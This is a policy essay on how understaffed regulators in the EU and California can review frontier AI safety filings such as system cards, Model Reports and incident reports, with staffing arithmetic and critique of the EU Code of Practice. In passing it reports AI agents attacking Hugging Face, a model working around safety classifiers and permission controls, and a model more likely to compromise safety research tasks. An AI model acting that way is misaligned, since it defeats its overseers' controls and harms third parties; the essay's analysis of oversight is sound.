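# Designing AI safety submissions that an understaffed regulator can review

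## What AI developers submit, and what reading it costs

Governments that regulate the most capable AI models do it largely through documents. The company that develops a model tests it, writes down what the tests showed and what it did about the dangers, and sends the result to a regulator. Officials read it and decide whether to accept it, ask questions or step in. Here, a submission means any document or data that a company gives a regulator as evidence of safety or compliance.

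The case for such rules starts from a shortage of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish facts about their systems and someone else checks them. Checking requires people who understand the tests, and the public bodies responsible, including the European Union's AI Office, have few of them. They also have little time. Some regulators must decide or respond by a set deadline, known as a review clock. Where the law sets no deadline, they have more or less until the next model comes out.

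How much a small team can find under those conditions depends partly on the form of the document. Reviewers can take ten minutes or two days to locate the same evidence, and they can spot a weak argument more easily when the company has had to write it down.

### Four kinds of submission

The most general document a developer submits is a company-wide safety framework. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organization-level policy for all of a developer's frontier systems. In it the company names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, how it will measure them, and the thresholds at which it will add safeguards. The reviewer has to decide whether the thresholds are sensible and whether the promises are specific enough for an outsider to tell if the company broke one. One framework can serve several regulators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)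 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points to a single compliance framework for both California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

A report on one model is narrower and usually much longer. The public version is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies that have signed the EU Code also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report, for each model with systemic risk. Much of the evidence in either document comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The reviewer decides whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, which can be a close judgment. In June, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that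 the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A company files an incident report to tell the regulator that something has gone wrong. The official reading it must decide how urgent the problem is and whether it invalidates anything the company wrote earlier, as sometimes happens. For example, Anthropic (2026) explained on its Transparency Hub that in August it had raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing. Alignment risk is the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend.

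The last kind is a summary of risks from internal use, which covers models a company runs in-house, sometimes months before release. The reviewer decides whether the company's internal controls are good enough, usually without being able to try the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used the time to harden its training infrastructure. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, among other lapses, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A reviewer can take that percentage on trust or spend hours asking how the monitoring works.

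These documents also depend on one another. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the overall danger from all its models, and uses each system card to explain how one new model changes that danger. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic reasoned that three stronger models had stayed below the novel-weapons threshold, so Haiku 5.5 did too. This reasoning is sensible and saves pages, but a reviewer who reads only the Haiku 5.5 card cannot check the conclusion, and a mistake about the stronger models carries over to the weaker one.

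### The length of system cards and the pace of releases

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ends on page 317. Its chemical and biological evaluations start on page 19, its cyber section on page 57 and its alignment assessment on page 98. About 56 pages near the end report general capabilities, from coding to spreadsheet work. An official concerned with catastrophic risk could mostly skip those pages, but would first have to know that they can be skipped.

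Other cards from 2026 also run to more than 100 pages. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, has 232, according to an online note titled *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*. The note's writer counted nine separate domains of risk and capability, each with its own methods. Anthropic's card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 has at least 133 pages, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has at least 210. The five cards total more than 1,100 pages.

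The cards also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, twelve days before the 317-page one. From early February to November 9, when Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic released at least thirteen models, or about one every three weeks, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. It published three cards in September alone.

OpenAI's output is harder to count because it comes in more pieces. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.5 in April, and published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent items, several of them addenda or updates to the cards of GPT-6 variants. An addendum may be short, but the reader also needs the original card to follow it.

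Developers also revise these documents after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 went through three dated rounds of changes in February. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its account of how it had tested alignment and what those tests could not establish. Many such changes are trivial, but the reader has to work out which ones are not. Two days after the June card appeared, Anthropic rewrote the description of one safeguard because it had changed the safeguard itself. Two weeks later it corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. In August it moved the rating back to "low", this time because it had reassessed the risk. An official who had noted only the rating would have had trouble telling the original error from the reassessment.

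### Completeness check, triage and full review

When a regulator announces that it has "reviewed" a filing, it could mean any of three quite different jobs.

A completeness check is a quick test of whether the required parts are present, made before anyone judges their content. A clerk can do it, but it needs a list of those parts, so it works best with a template, a fixed set of headings, questions or fields that every submission must fill in. The check catches omissions, which are surprisingly hard to notice without a list. A team at the Norwegian research institute Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data. The team had four earlier Anthropic cards to compare, but with a template the gap would have shown up as an empty field.

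Triage means sorting submissions by likely risk so that some get much more review time than others. An official might ask whether the model is the company's most capable, or whether the company itself has doubts. Mythos 5 would rank at the top by either test. Haiku 5.5 would rank near the bottom, because Anthropic used only automated tests for its chemical and biological capabilities, on the ground that the model was not at the frontier. But these signals come from the company's own account, so a regulator that sorts by admitted doubt will examine a candid developer closely and give little scrutiny to one that doesn't disclose its doubts.

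In a full review, a qualified reader tests the evidence and reasoning rather than just checking that they are there. The Simula team, a lead researcher and five contributors, did something close to this from outside. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* singled out a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic did report the result, but in the team's view it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

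That criticism looks fair about the sevenfold figure, which the card's executive summary omits. It looks less fair about suicide and self-harm, because the summary does mention worse answers on those topics, which the Simula team also listed among the regressions. A completeness check would not have caught the omission, since the figure was elsewhere in the document. Somebody had to read that far and compare the finding with the summary.

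Even a full review cannot confirm every claim. The Simula team could not confirm several of the strongest benchmark results, because reproducing them would take Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, very large computing budgets or model configurations that the public cannot use. The team found similar practices at other leading developers. A regulator could go further if it had the legal power to demand data, but without that power, more reviewing time would not let it confirm these results.

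### Box-ticking by companies and by officials

Box-ticking means filling in a required item without doing the safety work it describes, or checking the item off without testing that work. For example, a company employee might complete the field on cybersecurity testing with a sentence that would be true of any model, and an official might confirm only that the field contains a sentence. Each habit encourages the other, because a company that learns nobody checks what its answers say has less reason to put effort into them, and an official who only ever sees general phrases has nothing to test.

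Box-ticking is hard to prove from the outside, because a box-ticked form and an honest one can look alike. One example is OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, which follows an EU template and concerns data, not safety tests. OpenAI ticked yes when asked whether it had obtained private datasets from third parties outside certain licenses. It entered "N/A" in the field for listing the publicly known ones. In the field for a general description of the others, it wrote that it had worked with partners to access "data spanning a diverse set of domains". Every field has an entry, so the form passes a completeness check, but the reader learns very little. This doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any work. The template called for a general description and OpenAI gave one, so the question is at least as much at fault as the answer.

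Forms with fixed fields are quick to check, but developers can easily fill them in without saying anything of substance. One response is to ask for an argument instead. Buhl and colleagues favored the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must explain why the evidence is sufficient, which they stressed makes a safety case different from "a checklist of best practices". A careful reader will find an empty argument harder to accept than an empty answer on a form. But careful reading takes time and staff that regulators lack, and Buhl and colleagues themselves listed the capacity to review safety cases among the problems still to solve.

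### How many reviewers a regulator needs

The staffing arithmetic is simple. Reviewer-hours are the working hours that qualified staff spend on one submission, and:

reviewers needed = (submissions per year × reviewer-hours per submission) ÷ productive hours per reviewer per year

A hypothetical regulator, with numbers invented for illustration, receives 60 submissions a year. A full review takes 300 hours, and each reviewer has 1,400 productive hours a year after leave, training and meetings. Reviewing every submission in full would take 18,000 hours a year, or the work of about 13 reviewers.

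For a document the length of the June card, 317 pages, 300 hours is a little under an hour a page. Reading it once, at two minutes a page, would take between ten and eleven hours. Reviewers would spend the rest comparing the document with earlier ones, questioning the company and examining test data.

Now suppose that the office reads 12 submissions in full and gives the other 48 thirty hours each. The total falls to 5,040 hours, which is 3.6 reviewers. To see what the saving costs, assume that a full review catches a hidden flaw 80% of the time and a short one 20%. (Those rates are invented too, though patent offices and medicines regulators have left real evidence on hurried reviewers.)

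| How the office spends its time | Reviewers | Hidden flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all sixty | about 13 | 80% |
| Full review of 12 at random, short review of 48 | under 4 | 32% |
| The same hours, with triage that doubles a flawed filing's chance of full review | under 4 | 44% |

With random selection, a flawed filing has a one-in-five chance of a full review, so the office catches 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of the flaws. Triage raises that chance to two in five, so the office catches 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If ten of the sixty filings contain a hidden flaw, the office finds eight on average by fully reviewing every filing, about three with random selection, and between four and five with triage. Triage that good is worth having, but the office still misses more than half of the flaws, and eight of its twelve full reviews go to filings without a hidden flaw.

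The formula overstates the regulator's capacity in two ways. It treats reviewers as interchangeable, but a biologist may be of little use on the cyber section. It also spreads the work evenly over the year. At 1,400 hours a year, one person needs about eleven weeks for a 300-hour review, and at its 2026 pace Anthropic would release three or four more models in that time. Four people could finish the review in under three weeks if they did nothing else.

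A better form can also change other numbers in the invented example. If clearer documents let a short review catch 40% of flaws instead of 20%, the office catches 48% overall with random selection, slightly more than triage achieved with the old documents. If they instead cut a full review from 300 hours to 150, the same 5,040 hours cover 27 full reviews and 33 short ones, and the office catches 47%. But if companies learn the triage rule and write their filings so that a flawed one has only a one-in-ten chance of a full review, the office catches 26%, less than it would with random selection.

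## The European Union's Model Reports

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their systemic risks, meaning dangers big enough to affect public health, security or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It gives little detail on how a company should show that it has done this work. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, provides that detail. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise, in Commitment 7, to write a Model Report before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, reproduces the full text.

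Staff at the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, read these reports with little outside help. Companies need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, criticized this limit because it keeps the public from examining what companies do. Anyone can check a system card, as the Simula team did, but the AI Office is probably the only outside body that could catch a fault in an unpublished part of a Model Report.

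### The argument and the evidence

A reviewer with one free afternoon should start with the company's case for going ahead, under Measure 7.2, because most of the rest of the report is evidence for it. The company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This justification must include its safety margins, which allow for such things as tests that understate what the model can do. The company must also describe how it made the decision to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

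Measure 7.2 also requires the company to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it can't guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure. A useful condition would name a test and a score above which the argument fails. A condition such as "if the model's capabilities change materially" would apply to any model, and a reviewer couldn't use it. Unfortunately, the Code gives companies a reason to write vague conditions. A company has to update its report when one of its conditions is met, and precise conditions make it easier for the Office to tell that an update is due.

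Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, which adds many pages to the report. The company provides all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it explains what the tasks were, how it scored them, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities and, where possible, how people did on the same test. STREAM, a template for reporting dangerous-capability tests, gives more detail on what such a description needs. The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

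Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For a small team, this is one of the best ideas in the Code. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testing software crashed. A reviewer can't tell which from the score, but can often find out in a few minutes by reading a transcript.

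Five is a small sample, though. If a fault affects a share *p* of the transcripts, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen transcripts contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five samples will usually expose a test that was broken throughout, but they are nearly useless for finding rare behavior. Anthropic caught lapses in under 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's outputs, and five samples would include a lapse that rare less than once in 2,000 tries. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and to send a larger random sample if the Office asks. But the company draws the sample, and the Code sets no method for drawing it. The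 Office could easily close that gap by asking for a numbered list of transcripts and picking the numbers itself.

Measure 7.4 requires the company to attach or link to any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must also explain its choice of independent evaluator or, if none tested the model, justify that, for example by showing that it searched early and found nobody qualified. These reports are probably the quickest place to find disagreement with the company's account. The Simula team's strongest criticism of Anthropic's June card was based on a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, not on any of Anthropic's own tests.

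### Delivery at launch, and updates afterwards

The Office receives the various documents at different times.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Company-wide safety framework | Within five business days of the company's internal approval, which must come at least two weeks before launch |
| Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report first |
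| Updated Model Report | Normally within five business days of the company's internal approval |
| Detailed technical records | When the Office asks |

The framework sets out which risks the company will accept, so the Office can see the acceptance criteria before the results. The company submits the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

Under Measure 7.7, a company may use the 15-day delay only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification from Measure 7.2 and any information that changes the wider picture of systemic risk, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. This order suits a busy reader, who gets the argument first and can work out what evidence would support it. However, the model may have been on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the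 test results. At Anthropic's 2026 release pace, the full report on one model could arrive just as the next comes out.

After launch, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report whenever it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. Reasons could include a serious incident, new tools for the model, or a discovery that an old test was unsound. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, under a rule explained below.

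Every update includes a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. With those reasons, an official could tell in a minute which change to Anthropic's June alignment rating corrected an error and which was a reassessment.

### No page limit, no fixed form and no approval

Commitment 7 sets no page limit for Model Reports and does not require a summary at the front or a set order for the contents. An official could turn its measures into a checklist in an afternoon, but would then have to find each item in a report that every company lays out differently. Companies may also refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, which saves writing but means the reader has to fetch those documents. They may cover several models in one report if the work on one cannot be understood without the others.

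The Code also does not require prior approval. The company decides for itself that the risks are acceptable, sends the report and launches. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of suitable time for testing a model on one risk, but it sets no period for the Office to review the report. The Office therefore can't lose its chance to object by being slow, but no one has to read the report by any particular date.

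The Code's drafters did write a form for its Transparency chapter. The Model Documentation Form has fixed fields, each marked to show whether the information is for the Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The Commission has since published more templates for related documents. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes one meant to make incident reports more consistent. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which provides a detailed checklist for Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

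As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have issued a template for the Model Report. The closest alternative is an unofficial one from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's free template is for the company-wide framework, but it has sections on what Model Reports should contain and when to update them. The Office could negotiate a common layout in the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Companies that signed the Code set up the Taskforce to apply the Code consistently. At the fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, members discussed safety and copyright measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

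### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Appendix 2 is the closest thing in the Code to triage. It lets a company do less for a new model if the company can show that the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. American medical device law has a comparable rule for devices equivalent to an earlier one.

The company first needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment, after which the company found its risks acceptable and the Office received its Model Report. The company must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

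The new model then has to pass three tests, separately for each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on lightweight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

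A model might therefore pass on biological weapons risk but fail on cyberattack risk. Anthropic based its case for Haiku 5.5 on a similar comparison with stronger models.

If a model meets the criteria for a given risk, the company is excused from some of the most expensive duties. It need not hire independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before launch, or give outside researchers free access to study that risk afterwards. If the model meets the criteria for every identified risk, the company is also excused from the six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of its report. It still has to write a Model Report explaining how the model met the criteria.

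Reviewers can check a claim that one model is weaker than another against a short table of scores, while checking a claim that a model is safe in absolute terms could take weeks. A small team that accepted the comparison for weaker models would have more time for the most capable ones.

The weak point is that the company decides whether its model is similar enough to a reference model to qualify for the lighter duties. The Office does not have to agree before they apply, and a company with an approaching launch date has a strong incentive to find that its model qualifies. The lighter duties also remove the outside evaluators who would be most likely to notice a mistake. A reference model from before July 2025 may have no Model Report, so the reviewer may have nothing to compare the new report with.

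Small increases in ability could also add up. The second test allows minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but the Code doesn't make clear whether a model that passed this way can serve as the reference for the next one. It requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, which, read strictly, would rule out a model that skipped the external tests. On a looser reading, a company's models could become much more capable than its last fully tested one without any single increase looking large.

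If a reference model loses its status, perhaps after an incident, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases, and the new model can stay on the market in the meantime.

### Records on request and relief for small firms

Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, companies keep fuller descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards outside the Model Report and give them to the Office on request. They keep these descriptions for at least ten years after launch. They must also keep track of their key decisions, but need not compile those records until someone requests them. For an understaffed regulator, this is better than receiving everything at once, provided the report contains enough for a reviewer to know what to ask for. A reviewer who reads only that a safeguard "performed well" may not think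 to request the records of the tests it failed.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, may give less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity require it. This is fair to a company with two people on compliance, but it fits the report's purpose less well, because the danger from a model depends on what the model can do, not on the size of the company. A small company's tests also seem more likely to have gaps, and a reviewer is less likely to notice them in a less detailed report.

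### How many people read the reports

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that what the article called the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

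The two numbers probably describe much the same group of people. A few departures, or a count that left out support staff, could explain the gap, though this is a guess. Either way, about 40 is the figure to use for planning, and not all of those people read Model Reports.

Forkast, a news site, reported that the Office was later recruiting about 40 more contract staff, with applications due by September 8, 2026. Forkast is a weak source here because it dated the Office's first information requests to August 29, three days after other outlets had reported them. If the figure is right, the whole Office would grow to about 180 people. The safety unit would not double, though, because the new posts included lawyers and operations staff as well as technology specialists.

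Hiring is also slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in the autumn of 2025 that recruitment took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office then had more than 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. Virkkunen's figure the following June suggests that it fell short. Applicants need EU citizenship, and advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. The UK's AI Security Institute pays more and hires most nationalities. It had about 250 people, around 90 of them technical, although it had no law to enforce.

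The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for a safety unit of 100 people, in a statement that Zacherl also reproduces. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Suppose ten of the unit's 40 people only read Model Reports and, as in the invented regulator above, each has 1,400 productive hours a year and a full review takes 300 hours. They could finish about 46 reviews a year. If ten companies each sent eight reports or updates a year, the team could fully review a little over half of the 80. If it received 300, it could fully review about 15%. Ten full-time readers may be a generous assumption, because the unit also has to read frameworks and incident reports and talk to companies. The chairs observed that staff constantly had to meet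 urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

### The Office's powers and its first formal requests

For the first year of these obligations, the Office relied on talks with companies. The European Commission said in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these "technical compliance dialogues" were its first tool of choice and would continue. On August 2, 2026, it gained formal powers for when talks are not enough. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, restrict sales or order a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Another regulation, in force since August 10, covers how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations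 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The first formal step was a set of questions, which the Office sent out on August 24 in a document called "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients included more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents AI companies in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request was less simple than its title suggested.

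The Commission sent different questions to two groups of companies, Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered the Commission's informal questions, had to explain how they followed EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and security, while the Commission left out others because it had already been in close contact with them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

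The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they physically protect the buildings and machines. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

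Much of this should already be in a Model Report. Measure 7.3, for example, covers security and the resources given to outside evaluators. The Commission has not said why it asked again. One likely reason is that some recipients never signed the Code and so owe no Model Report under it. Meta, for one, had refused to sign. Or the reports may have left these questions unanswered, which would be more worrying.

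A common questionnaire has clear advantages for a small office, which can write it once and send it to every company. One security specialist can read all the security answers side by side and notice that one company has described its access controls in two lines and another in ten pages. Officials can also see immediately which companies haven't replied. When Model Reports have different layouts, officials have to do a lot of searching to find the same things.

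The office loses the ability to follow up on something odd. Every company gets the same questions, so they have to be general, and general questions encourage box-ticking. The answers also lack the argument that Measure 7.2 requires, so a company can list its security measures without explaining why they are enough.

By November the Office was asking more pointed questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Such questions take more staff time to write, but a company can't answer them with boilerplate.

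### Too much paper, or too few readers

While the Code was still in draft, companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act and would be too burdensome, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The European Commission answers that signing the Code reduces the administrative burden, because a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way. This is probably true, but it only compares a company's options and doesn't address whether the Office can use all the pages that the Code produces.

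Critics on the other side complain that the Office can't check what it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarized in November, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power that companies use. Virkkunen answered in June by citing the Office's headcount, help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the powers that were about to take effect. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, a post that was vacant in autumn 2025.

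The second complaint seems stronger. Judging whether the Model Reports work would require knowing how many the Office has received, how many hours it spends on each, and how often a reviewer has found something wrong. The figure of 40 people doesn't show any of this. The companies are still right to object to the paperwork, since pages that nobody has time to read cost them money and protect no one. A short standard section at the front, with the argument, the conditions under which it fails and a guide to the evidence, would help both sides and take little extra work. It would not satisfy the letter's signatories, because a reviewer can't confirm a test result by reading about it. The Office would have to run its own tests, and the same 40 people would have to do that work.

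## Frontier AI filings in California, New York and Illinois

American states require companies to submit much less to officials than the EU does. Companies post their main safety documents on their own websites and send the state mostly incident reports and short summaries. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

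California's and New York's laws cover nearly the same companies. Both apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with less computation doesn't qualify, however capable it is. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

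### What companies file in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, creates four kinds of document. Two go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response.

| Document | Where it goes | When | What officials must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide safety framework | Company's website | Company reviews it yearly and publishes material changes within 30 days | Nothing |
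| Transparency report on each model | Company's website | By release | Nothing |
| Incident report | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Review it |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Keep it secure |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

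The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and its protection against theft of the model. An official could check for all ten in an hour or so. Judging the answers is harder because the law sets no standard for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says a company only has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks.

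The law requires a company to follow its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, just as they have a reason to write vague conditions in an EU Model Report.

Transparency reports have a similar weakness. Every frontier developer must publish seven facts about a new model, such as its release date, its supported languages and a way to contact the company. These are easy to compare but reveal almost nothing about safety. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They may put all of this in a system card with no index. An official reviewing a card like Anthropic's 317-page one from June would have to search it for all eleven items.

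An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Late amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES, which are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders like the Simula team therefore can't check the summaries, and nobody in government is legally required to, though officials may still read them.

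### Two posts at Cal OES

Governor Newsom proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53 in the 2026–27 budget, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same request included three posts and $668,000 to help local governments plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. Cal OES has about 1,900 posts in total.

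The administration said the SB 53 money would pay for setting up the two reporting channels, but did not mention reading the submissions. Cost estimates from the bill's passage had omitted Cal OES because of the late amendments. The administration also proposed $2.2 million and eight positions for legal work at the state's Department of Justice, four times as many positions as it proposed for receiving the filings. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

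Under the assumptions used for the invented regulator above, two people have 2,800 productive hours a year. That is plenty for quarterly summaries. If six companies each sent four a year, Cal OES could spend more than 100 hours on each, assuming its staff did nothing else. But two people could not fully review every system card, since the cards for Anthropic's thirteen recent models alone would take 3,900 hours.

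SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given California a more specialized regulator, a Board of Frontier Models that would issue guidance and set auditing standards. Under SB 53, the reports instead go through a secure portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the state's cybersecurity center. That placement makes more sense for reports about hacking than for reports about biological weapons.

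Cal OES has attracted at least one specialist. In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the law. Thirteen people wrote it. One of them, Michael Chen, has since moved from Oxford to Cal OES. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers is now at OpenAI.

### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

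California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

The definition of a critical safety incident makes the state's conclusion easy to understand. It covers theft of a model, tampering with one, or loss of control over one, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the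 Assembly committee, the changes made to meet opponents' concerns included narrowing some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

This threshold screens out most incidents before Cal OES receives anything. Two people can probably read every report of a death or a billion-dollar loss. They won't hear about most near misses, which are more common and often show the same weakness with less harm. The company also judges first whether an incident qualifies, so officials don't see the borderline cases it leaves out.

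Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The quarterly summary might therefore have been the only confidential filing under SB 53 to cover that model's risks, and it could have arrived in October.

### Sorting incident reports

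Carnegie's guide (Ziosi et al.) treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It calls on the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If California lowers the reporting threshold to do that, it will need a better reporting form.

The law requires an incident report to give at least the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The last field is useful because outsiders are least likely to notice an internal incident. But none of these four fields directly shows how urgent the report is.

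Suppose a lower threshold brought Cal OES 400 reports a year, and an official needed five hours to judge how serious each one was. Sorting them would take 2,000 of the two employees' 2,800 hours, leaving 800 hours for 20 investigations of 40 hours each, or 5% of the reports. If a better form cut sorting to one hour per report, they could investigate 60 reports, or 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first page of an incident report deserves more attention than the rest.

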